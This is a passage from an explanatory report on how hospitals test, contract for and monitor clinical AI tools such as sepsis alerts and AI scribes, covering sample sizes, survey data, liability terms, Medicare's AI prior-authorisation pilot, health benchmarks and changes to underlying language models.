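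Checking for bias takes even more data, because each group needs enough cases of its own. If patients over 80 account for a fifth of all cases, the hospital needs about 24,600 patients to estimate sensitivity in that group to within 5 percentage points.

Comparing products also requires many cases. A hospital that tests two tools on separate groups of patients needs about 900 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 85%. Running both tools on the same patients usually takes fewer cases, because both are then tested on the same mix of easy and difficult cases. This is a good reason to run the finalists side by side, as McLeod had planned.

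### How many hospitals test locally

Surveys report very different rates of local testing, mostly because they count different things. The newest national rates come from the 2024 American Hospital Association survey, because Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 survey did not cover evaluation. Chang and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 survey, published by ONC, includes both a broad and a strict count of local testing among hospitals that use predictive AI.

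| Share of hospitals that evaluated on local data | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few of their models | 80% | 82% | 73% | 74% |
| All or most of their models | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |

The generous count barely changed while the strict count rose considerably, so hospitals that already tested some models seem to have extended testing to more of them. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) independently analysed the same survey in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and found almost identical rates on the strict count. The 44% in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* also comes from the 2023 survey and matches the strict count for bias, so it does not contradict the higher figures.

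In 2024, another 15% of hospitals did not know whether they had evaluated accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they had evaluated bias. Few hospitals therefore said they had tested nothing. But the survey normally went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, so a "don't know" is hardly reassuring.

The breakdown by hospital type does not state which count it uses, but the rates fit the strict one.

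| Type of hospital, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
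| Uses the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another record vendor | 52% | 45% |

Belonging to a system makes a much larger difference than size. The survey's wording may explain part of this. It asked about evaluation on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if a larger hospital in its group had done the test. Independent hospitals have no such partner, and only 41% of them had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models.

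These rates probably overstate how much hospitals learn before buying. The survey had no questions about when the test took place, how many cases it included or whether it had ever led a hospital to reject a product. It covered only predictive models, so it gives no rate for scribes. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports a much smaller survey, of just over two dozen leaders, in which 92% of health systems tested outside vendors' AI before deployment. This "testing" ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots and informal checks, and only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for it.

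### Whether shared testing can fill the gap

Hospitals with too few cases to test a product alone can share a test. Five small hospitals with 60 cases a year each would together have 300, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in one year. The vendor would also face one demanding test instead of five weak ones, as with any shared requirement.

A pooled result can still hide large differences between hospitals, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model, so a tool could pass the shared test and do badly at one of the five. Each hospital should therefore also run the tool for a few months without showing staff its alerts. With 300 patients, the hospital could measure the share who trigger an alert to within about 4 percentage points, without having to establish who was ill. If that share is far from the one in the shared test, the hospital has reason to look for a fault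 or an important difference in its patients.

Hospitals can also share in simpler ways. Rusanov and colleagues suggest that a clinic without the resources for a full test work with one that has similar equipment and patients and can share its data. If that is impossible, the clinic should at least compare its own patients and scanners with those in the vendor's test. They advise against testing on public datasets, because the vendor may have trained its model on them. For the same reason, a shared testing service has to keep its test cases from vendors and replace them regularly.

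Large health systems have begun to build the necessary facilities. UPMC, a hospital group based in Pittsburgh, built a platform, Ahavi, that tests outside vendors' models on patient records with identifying details removed. UPMC Enterprises, the group's commercial and investment arm, promotes the platform alongside its survey, so it has an interest in the finding that most health systems are poorly equipped. UPMC built Ahavi to check models before using them in its own hospitals, and a small rural hospital would still need to know whether UPMC's patients resemble its own.

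A mistake in a shared test can also affect every hospital that relies on it. Ontario's purchase, a form of shared testing, put 20 scribes with known errors on an approved list for the whole province. A testing service therefore needs to publish its methods and minimum scores, and hospitals should be wary if vendors pay for the tests and can choose who runs them.

The hospital also needs permission to publish results under the products' names. The Perth hospital compared six contouring products, but Rusanov and colleagues did not reveal which vendor got which score, to comply with requests for privacy. Another clinic can copy their method, but it can't use their results to avoid the product that scored 1 out of 5 for performance.

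## Writing the contract so that evidence continues after purchase

Even a good local test covers only one version of a product, used by one hospital's staff on its patients over a few months. The vendor may replace the model soon afterwards. The hospital may open a cancer unit or buy a new laboratory analyser, so that the model receives data unlike the test data. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers standard software contracts inadequate for AI partly because models change through updates and drift as their data change.

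Staff also change how they use a tool. Suppose 5% of a scribe's drafts contain a serious error. During the pilot, doctors read closely and catch 80% of these errors, so 1% of the notes they sign still have one. A year later they trust the scribe more and catch only 40%, so 3% of signed notes have one. A new test of the scribe's drafts would not detect this increase, because the error rate in the drafts is still 5%.

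The Council's guide includes a checklist of contract terms that can keep safety evidence coming after purchase. Signed contracts are seldom public, so little is known about how hospitals and vendors usually settle these terms, but the burden each term would place on a vendor indicates the vendor's likely objections.

### Notice and testing before an update

The Council suggests 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches. The vendor would supply release notes and a record of the tests it ran before release. The hospital could try the update in a test environment, delay or reject it, and return to the old version if the new one performed worse. If a device has a predetermined change control plan, the vendor would also have to follow it.

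The most useful record compares the old and new versions on the same cases, including those where they disagree. Two versions of a fracture detector might each find 90 of 100 fractures, yet the new one could miss ten hip fractures that the old one found. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 source attributes again with every model update, because federal rules will stop requiring this after December 28.

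A vendor with 200 customers cannot support a different version for each, and a long notice period can delay a correction that protects patients. A reasonable compromise is to require a test report only when the model or its alarm threshold changes, and to let the hospital delay an update for a fixed period.

The clause also needs a consequence for failing to deliver the test report. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year and may withhold 5%, or $7,500, if the report does not arrive. Testing the update would cost the vendor $20,000, so it skips the test. If three customers have the same clause and pay the same price, the vendor would lose $22,500 by skipping the test, which is more than the test costs.

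### Performance thresholds with remedies

The Council's checklist includes accuracy thresholds, monitoring for drift, notice when performance falls and penalties for missing agreed levels. Together these terms produce a regular series of results, which a single test before purchase cannot provide.

Vendors can fairly object that they do not control everything that affects the results. A sepsis alert may get worse because the hospital changed how it records blood tests. A result can also fall below the threshold by chance, for example when the contract requires a sensitivity of at least 75% and the hospital measures it every quarter.

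| Sepsis cases checked in the quarter | Chance of a result below 75% if the true sensitivity is still 80% | Chance of a result below 75% if it has fallen to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 76% |
| 246 | 3% | 96% |

With 60 cases, a sound product would fail about one quarter in eight, so a vendor would be unwise to accept an automatic penalty. The contract could instead require an investigation after one low result and a remedy after two in a row. The chance of failing two given quarters in a row would be less than 2% for a product that still had 80% sensitivity and about 57% for one that had fallen to 70%. Waiting for two results would take six months, so the hospital should keep the right to switch the tool off sooner.

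The remedy could be retraining at the vendor's expense, a lower fee, or the right to end the contract without a penalty. The vendor could be excused if the hospital had changed its data without warning.

### Logs, incident reports and audits

Without a log of what the tool did for each patient, a hospital investigating a missed sepsis case may be unable to tell whether the alert failed to fire or a nurse dismissed it. The Council recommends that the hospital own the tool's inputs and outputs, but listing the fields to log also helps: the time, the model version, the score, the threshold and the staff's response. Vendors may worry about storage costs and about revealing how the model works. A fixed list addresses both concerns because it leaves out the model's internal calculations.

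The Council suggests that vendors return the hospital's data within a set period after the contract ends, such as 30 days, in a format that other software can read. The returned data should include the logs, since a patient may bring a claim long after the hospital has changed vendors. Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to keep their own record of the alerts staff overrode, the outputs they reversed and the time each review took.

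Incident reports cover failures that a hospital's own logs cannot show, including those at other hospitals. If a scribe leaves out a drug allergy in one clinic, the vendor's other customers all need to know. The Council gives 24 to 48 hours as an example deadline for reporting security incidents. It also wants vendors to help investigate model failures and report the root cause. Vendors may fear that a report will read like an admission of fault, or that they will have to report every misspelt word. The parties can agree on which errors count as serious, keep the affected hospital's name out of reports, and state that a report does not admit liability.

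An audit lets the hospital check the vendor's account against the vendor's own files. The Council's checklist mentions a right to audit security controls in the main contract, but puts audits of validation documents among the terms for the patient-data agreement. A hospital that copies only the main-contract term could inspect the vendor's security controls but not its test results. Vendors have reason to resist separate audits by dozens of customers who all want to see confidential files. One independent audit a year, with a report that all customers can read, would cost less. Hospitals could keep the right to their own audit after a serious incident.

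### Permission to publish results

The checklist includes "confidentiality of test results and performance metrics" among the terms that protect intellectual property. A hospital that accepts this term without an exception may be unable to share its own test results in a form that helps anyone else. For example, the Perth hospital that compared six radiotherapy products published the scores without the vendors' names.

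The Council advises hospitals to accept no limits on reporting safety events to the FDA or other regulators. That advice doesn't cover reports to neighbouring hospitals or medical journals, so the contract needs to permit those separately. Vendors can reasonably fear an unfair study, perhaps of a badly installed product. The hospital could send them the manuscript 30 days before publication and let them correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but not block publication.

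### What ECRI has built and what it has announced

This permission should also cover ECRI, the non-profit that evaluates medical products. In August, Taylor reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026) that healthcare providers could now report AI-related risks to ECRI. By November 18, ECRI had begun to receive these reports, according to its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

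The network can alert hospitals to a fault, but it cannot measure how common the fault is. Twenty reports about one scribe and five about another may only mean that four times as many hospitals use the first. Staff are also more likely to report a wrong drug in a note than a sepsis alert that never appeared, because they may not know there should have been an alert.

Monitoring performance over time is still only a plan. Schabacker announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and that ECRI was looking for American hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. The announcement concerned AI-enabled devices, so it may not help with scribes or with alerts that the FDA does not regulate.

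In the meantime, hospitals have to monitor their own tools. Schabacker questioned how much protection a nominal human check provides, since a hospital can know that a clinician glanced at an X-ray without knowing how often reviewers catch serious errors. He also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to act when something goes wrong. The contract should let the hospital suspend a tool without the vendor's consent, so that this person can act.

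### How liability changes the reason to test

Liability terms affect testing even if they never mention it. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims, and a cap limits how much a party can owe. Suppose testing costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by d. If the vendor bears a share s of the loss, testing saves it money when:

s × d × L > C

In a hypothetical example, a $300,000 testing programme lowers the chance of a $10 million loss from 10% to 4%. The expected saving is 6% of $10 million, or $600,000, so testing saves the vendor money only if the vendor would bear more than half the loss.

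| Contract term | Vendor's expected saving from testing | Does a $300,000 programme pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor bears the whole loss | $600,000 | Yes |
| Vendor bears a quarter of it | $150,000 | No |
| Vendor's liability is capped at $150,000 | $9,000 | No |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor in full | $0 | No |

The calculation leaves out lost sales and damage to reputation, which also give the vendor a reason to test. When the hospital bears the loss, it has the stronger reason to test but lacks access to the model and to other hospitals' data.

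The Council's checklist recommends mutual liability caps and mutual indemnities. These are better than the one-sided terms that the Council reports some vendors using, but equal caps can still favour the vendor. A hospital will rarely owe its vendor much more than the fee, while a faulty product could cause losses of millions. The hospital can ask for a higher cap, or no cap, on the vendor's liability for harm to patients.

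More liability does not always produce more testing. A small company may be unable to pay a $10 million claim whatever it has signed, which is why the Council has hospitals check vendors' insurance. A vendor may also avoid looking for faults, because a test report that reveals one could become evidence in a lawsuit. Liability therefore works better alongside a specific duty to test than in place of one.

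Doctors have their own interest in these terms. On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published an issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argues that doctors cannot be the last safeguard against AI errors when they have no say in much of how developers build the tools and hospitals deploy them (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

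The AMA's argument is strongest for faults a doctor cannot see, such as an alarm threshold that suits younger patients better than older ones. It is weaker when a doctor signs a note that plainly names the wrong drug. A vendor that counts the clinician's check as a safety control may also use it to blame the clinician when an error is missed.

The brief does not bind vendors or hospitals. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability for injuries caused by AI products. If such laws passed, injured patients would have more reason to pursue developers and hospitals. A hospital that had indemnified its vendor could then end up paying for the vendor's liability as well as its own.

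### Medicare's checks on its AI vendors

A Medicare pilot provides a rare public record of a purchaser checking AI vendors after signing. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026. Doctors there need advance approval (prior authorisation) for more than a dozen procedures if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. Six companies use AI to help review the requests for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. WISeR differs from a hospital's purchase because it decides on payment rather than treatment, but CMS also had to hold its vendors to their agreements.

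CMS wrote to four of the six vendors in the first three months. Hanson quotes the letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

| Vendor and state | Date of letter, 2026 | Problem that CMS raised | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; most causes resolved |
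| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Technical faults; deadlines met as of February 28 |
| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17 | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials | None released |

CMS may have demanded different things from the four. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that obtained the records, lists the letters as requests for information or for corrective action plans. CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. According to an alert from the law firm Parker Poe, *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), CMS also required a plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit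 on decisions.

The 72-hour limit worked much as a contract threshold should, because CMS could count late decisions and act within weeks. It was less useful for checking whether the decisions were right. EFF had asked for any tests of the vendors' technology for accuracy, bias or hallucinations, but its list of the released documents includes no such tests, though it does include a guide to audits and quality measures. In Texas, according to a news report cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Human review therefore mattered, but the AI was not necessarily wrong whenever clinicians changed the result, since it may have been set up to pass doubtful cases to a person.

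The payment terms also give vendors a weak reason to improve. CMS pays them a share of the spending they avert, and EFF found that a low quality score reduces the payment by only 5% to 10%. Even after a 10% cut, a vendor would earn more if poor reviewing raised averted spending by over 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). CMS pays nothing for denials that patients overturn on appeal, but not every wrong denial leads to an appeal. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that CMS, however, expects vendors to try to get decisions right the first time and can remove a vendor if it finds deficiencies.

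About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was not fully functional or fully tested. Innovaccer blamed changing requirements and too little time. CMS kept to the start date anyway, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A hospital with the right to delay an update could make the same mistake if it has already promised staff a launch date.

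The letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed. But an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had once completed in about two weeks.

Most of this became public because EFF sued in March under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. Democratic lawmakers also pressed CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). EFF released about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 others on October 27 (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). The October release included the letters to the four vendors, although Parker Poe had reported the action against Virtix on September 2. The Act does not cover private hospitals,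 so their complaints to vendors will usually stay private unless the contract lets them publish.

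## Buying tools built on general-purpose models

A contract binds the vendor, but many vendors do not control the model inside their product. A general-purpose model is a large model, usually a language model, built for many uses, which vendors adapt for health care. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make them. A hospital that buys a scribe built on one depends partly on tests by a company it may have no contract with.

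### The chain from the model company to the hospital

OpenAI (2026) names the scribe companies Abridge and Ambience among the firms that build on its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. A typical scribe first uses speech-recognition software to turn the recorded conversation into text. The vendor then sends that text to the language model, along with its own instructions and perhaps parts of the patient's record. The model returns a draft, which the vendor's software formats and places in the record. An error can enter at any of these steps, but the language model's developer normally tests only its own part.

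American law requires every firm in the chain to protect the patient data it handles. Under HIPAA, a hospital must sign a business associate agreement with an outside firm that handles patient data for it, and that firm needs a similar agreement with its own subcontractors. The agreements limit what each firm may do with the data and require it to report breaches, but they don't require anyone to show that the tool's notes are accurate.

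| Link | What a hospital can expect to pass along it | What tends to stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Model company to vendor | Public test results, usage policy, technical instructions, data agreement | Unpublished test results, details of the training data |
| Vendor to hospital | Data agreement, sales material, answers to questions | The model's name and version, the vendor's instructions to it, error counts |
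| Hospital to clinician | Training and rules on use | Most of what the vendor disclosed |
| Clinician back to model company | Serious errors, if the vendor forwards them | Mistakes that clinicians quietly correct |

The last row matters because a model company cannot fix a fault it does not know about. OpenAI does not train its models on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals. This protects patients' privacy, but it also means that a doctor's correction of a wrong dose will not improve the model unless someone reports the error separately.

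Vendors also cite a model's benchmark scores as if they measured the finished product. Commure, which sells AI for clinical and billing work, tells buyers that the Anthropic models it uses are state of the art on nearly all tested benchmarks, and describes a health benchmark in some detail. Those scores measure Anthropic's models, so a buyer still needs to know how well Commure's software performs with its own instructions and data.

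### What the AI Act requires model companies to document

European law asks more of the first link. Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027. The model company must write documentation for firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and keep it up to date. The documentation has to give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. An annex sets out the minimum contents:

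- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it suits;
- its release date, licence and acceptable-use policy;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and what a firm needs to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the company selected them.

The EU AI Act's list of information that model companies must give vendors does not include test results, so a scribe vendor could receive every item without learning how often the model makes up a drug. The vendor can argue that it needs such figures to understand the model's limitations, but the Act also lets the model company protect its trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they normally answer a vendor's request for further information within 14 days.

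A hospital that buys a finished scribe has no right to these documents under Article 53. It can ask the vendor for them, although the vendor may have to keep some parts confidential. But a European hospital that builds its own tool, such as a program that drafts discharge letters, and runs it under its own name counts as a firm building on the model, so it can ask the model company for the documents directly. American hospitals have no equivalent right, but a vendor that also sells in Europe should already have the documents and can share them with little effort.

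### What model companies sell to hospitals

A hospital can also buy directly from the company that develops the model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare on January 8, 2026 and named eight early customers, including HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai. The product cites medical sources in its answers and can draw on a hospital's own policies. Hospitals can get audit logs, control of the encryption keys and a business associate agreement.

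Anthropic followed within days with Claude for Healthcare, which Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* describes as a set of tools for healthcare providers and insurers with "HIPAA-ready infrastructure". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push* (2026) reports that hospitals can use it with protected health data. Google's MedGemma, released in 2025, is instead a family of medical models whose weights developers can download and run themselves. Google tells them to validate the models for their own use first.

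A hospital that buys directly from a model's developer has a contract with the firm that knows most about the model. But the hospital then takes over much of the work a vendor would otherwise do, including writing the model's instructions and testing the resulting tool. Developers' published scores on health benchmarks are a starting point for that testing.

### How the health benchmarks produce a score

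OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, and physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, according to The National Law Review's *HealthBench*. HealthBench Professional, a newer set, has 525 conversations written by physicians about clinical questions, documentation and research. Model companies report results on both in their system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model.

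Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something harmful. A second language model checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks about a painful, swollen knee, and a reply earns eight points for recommending an urgent examination, five for asking about other drugs and three for plain language. It loses six for recommending ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding with warfarin. A reply that earns all 16 available points but also recommends ibuprofen ends up with 10, or 63%. A short, safe reply that only recommends the examination scores 50%. A good average can therefore include dangerous advice, much as Ontario's scribe vendors could offset inaccurate notes with points earned elsewhere.

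Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria, so the companies also publish scores adjusted for length. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, both published in September.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
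|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 56.9 | 66.7 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 64.7 | 62.1 |

On HealthBench Professional, Fable scores higher than Astra before the adjustment for reply length and lower after it. The adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It lowered Fable's score by 12.1 points, which implies an average reply of about 6,100 characters (2,000 + 500 × 12.1 ÷ 1.47). Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters. A vendor using either model could truthfully claim the higher score by choosing whether to report the adjusted or unadjusted results.

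The final gap of 2.6 points is also weak evidence that Astra is better. Each company ran its own test, and Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, as the grader. A different grader might judge borderline replies differently.

Some versions of HealthBench can no longer distinguish good models from slightly better ones. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on, the five models in OpenAI's table all scored between 95.1 and 95.6. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult cases, Astra scored 36.6. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress because it thinks the remaining differences between leading models on the original HealthBench are close to noise.

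Published scores can also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's health results 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the tests incorrectly. A hospital should check any score it receives from a vendor against the current card for the exact model in the product.

### What the scores omit about a hospital's use

Anthropic tested the models without tools or customised instructions and at the highest reasoning setting, conditions that differ from those in a working product. A scribe works under the vendor's instructions, and the vendor may choose a lower setting because it is faster and cheaper. OpenAI measures capabilities at the highest setting but safety at the lowest, because most use happens there, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*. A hospital should therefore ask which setting its vendor uses.

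HealthBench conversations also begin as text. They cannot show whether a scribe transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" when a child is crying in the room, or whether its notes suit a cardiology clinic that works in Dutch. HealthBench Professional includes documentation tasks, but a model that writes a good note from a clean prompt may do worse with an hour of interrupted speech.

PhysicianBench tests AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software, on work closer to what hospitals do. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 100 cases from 21 specialties, in which an agent has to find information in a simulated health record, act on it and document what it did. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. This standard is strict, because with an average of 6.7 checkpoints per case, an agent with a 95% chance of passing each one independently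 would complete only about 71% of cases (0.95^6.7). But each specialty has only about five cases on average, too few for a cardiology department to judge how an agent would do there.

OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health questions with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than theirs. This is good evidence about written answers to such questions but weaker evidence about medical practice, since doctors do not normally write chat replies. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation of an earlier comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI had not opened the new results to external review.

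The same announcement also reports that, in actual use, the share of health replies that automated monitors flagged for at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 2.9% and a fall from 1% to 0.29% would both fit, and a hospital considering a purchase would need to know which was correct. The figure also comes mostly from the public's use of ChatGPT, not from use by hospital staff.

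### Whether hospitals prompted any of this work

Hospitals' influence is clearest in the privacy terms. When OpenAI launched its health products, it wrote that many clinicians had to rely on their own AI tools because their organisations were adopting AI too slowly, often because of regulatory constraints. It presented the products as a way to close that gap. Hospitals could not lawfully send patient data to a firm without a business associate agreement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer terms and systems that meet this requirement. As with device cybersecurity, hospitals' demand was effective because a law gave every American hospital the same reason to make it.

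There is much less evidence that hospitals prompted tests of accuracy. OpenAI says more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 sample replies by June. Their work probably made the tests more realistic, but they took part as expert advisers, and OpenAI does not mention any hospital that required such a test before buying. Boston Children's Hospital says an earlier custom tool let it "prove value in a secure environment", but it gives no results.

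The closest example of an evaluation built with a buyer is a study with Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. OpenAI reports that clinicians made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when they used a tool based on its models. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark result because it comes from routine care. Penda helped run the study, but that doesn't show it would have refused the product without one.

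User complaints may have led Anthropic to loosen a safeguard. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to prevent misuse, and expected this to frustrate legitimate users. In August it narrowed the block, which it said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) would let the model help health professionals with more clinical tasks. Anthropic consulted outside experts and asked users for more feedback, but did not attribute the change to hospital customers.

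Regulation does not explain the health scores either. Anthropic's compliance framework for the European code and a California law covers large-scale risks, such as help with making weapons. Its health results are in a separate chapter of the system card, alongside coding and legal work. The most visible use of health scores is in marketing. OpenAI cited HealthBench when it launched its health products, and Commure cites the newer version to its own customers.

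Hospitals can write their own tests. Stanford researchers built MedHELM, a benchmark of real clinical tasks. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called OpenAI's HealthBench "directionally aligned in spirit" with MedHELM, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. If several large hospitals refused to buy tools without results on a test like MedHELM, it would be much easier to tell whether their demands had changed what model companies test.

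### How the model beneath a product can change

A vendor may replace its model to save money or improve its notes. The model can also change in at least three ways without any decision by the vendor.

The model company may update a model without changing its name. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is a separate document from the original system card. A contract that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not specify which version the hospital had tested.

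A different model may answer some requests. When Anthropic's safety filter flags a biology question to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. The August change reduced these switches by about 85%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this worked when outside evaluators tested Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered flagged questions, and in its coding tool, only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, the user got a refusal unless the developer had turned on a fallback.

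An average error rate can hide the effect of a fallback model on an AI scribe. Suppose the main model makes a serious error in 4% of notes and the fallback in 10%, and that 2% of consultations trigger the filter and go to the fallback. The overall rate is then 4.12%, too close to 4% for anyone to notice. In a poisoning clinic where half the consultations triggered the filter, it would be 7%. These numbers are invented, but a vendor can find the real ones if it records which model wrote each note.

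Finally, the underlying model may become unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind. Access had returned by August. A vendor that relied on the model could not have given its customers 30 days' notice before switching to another, even if its contract required it.

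### Replacing the model beneath a scribe

Suppose a hospital tests its AI scribe on 400 recorded consultations in spring. In autumn, the vendor replaces the scribe's language model but leaves everything else, including the speech-recognition software, unchanged.

| Earlier evidence | Does it still hold? | Who can renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the speech recognition | Yes | Vendor confirms that this part is unchanged |
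| Security certificates | Mostly, for the vendor's own systems | Vendor |
| Patient-data agreements | Only if they cover the new model and its supplier | Vendor; the hospital's privacy officer checks |
| Hazard log | The list of hazards holds, but not the risk ratings or the tests of controls | Vendor, with a clinician |
| Health benchmark scores | No | Model company |
| Counts of wrong drugs, omissions and inventions | No | Vendor first, then the hospital |
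| Results by language, accent and specialty | No | Vendor, or the hospital for groups the vendor lacks |
| Time saved and share of text that doctors edit | No | Hospital |
| The 400 recordings and the agreed correct notes | Yes, as test material | Whoever may lawfully keep them |

The last row makes the rest much easier. The vendor can run the 400 consultations through the new model and have clinicians compare the notes without knowing which model wrote them. Only the vendor can easily do this before the change, because the model company does not have the vendor's instructions or the recordings, and the hospital usually cannot use the new version until the vendor provides it. If privacy rules require the hospital to delete its recordings, scripted consultations like those at McLeod Health can replace them.

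Suppose the old model made serious errors in 20 of the 400 notes and the new one in 16, correcting 14 of the old errors but introducing 10 others. Chance could easily produce a difference this size, so the vendor should not advertise an improvement. The 10 new errors are more informative. If six of them are missing drug allergies, the vendor can change its instructions or add an automatic check, then rerun the test.

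A hospital's doctors have learned where the old model went wrong and may not look for different mistakes, so they need to know what the vendor found when it compared the new model with the old one. A clinician should also check a random sample of real notes in the first weeks. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 300 notes would support a serious-error rate below 1%. A small hospital might manage to check only 50, and finding none in those would support only a rate below about 6%, so it has to rely more on the vendor's comparison and can reasonably insist on seeing it.

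If its model becomes unavailable, a vendor might have to replace it within a day, which is too little time to do any of this. The vendor can prepare by running the same 400 consultations through a standby model. Before signing, a hospital can ask for the name of the standby model and both sets of results.

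## Comparing procurement with the oversight of frontier models

The language model inside a hospital's AI scribe may also be able to help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, and testing the scribe's notes would not reveal this. Governments and model companies have separate arrangements for overseeing the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. These arrangements also make developers produce safety evidence, but about other harms and for other readers.

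### The rules in December 2026

Most of the current rules build on safety frameworks that companies first wrote for themselves. In its framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will look for in a new model, how it will test for them and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. For example, a company might compare how far novices get, with and without the model's help, in planning how to grow a dangerous virus. If the model's help takes them past a set threshold, the company would block such requests and protect the model's files against theft. Twenty leading companies signed commitments of this kind around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can later change them.

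*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and identifies four duties common to all of them: assessing a model's risks, reducing them, writing a safety framework and publishing it, sometimes with redactions.

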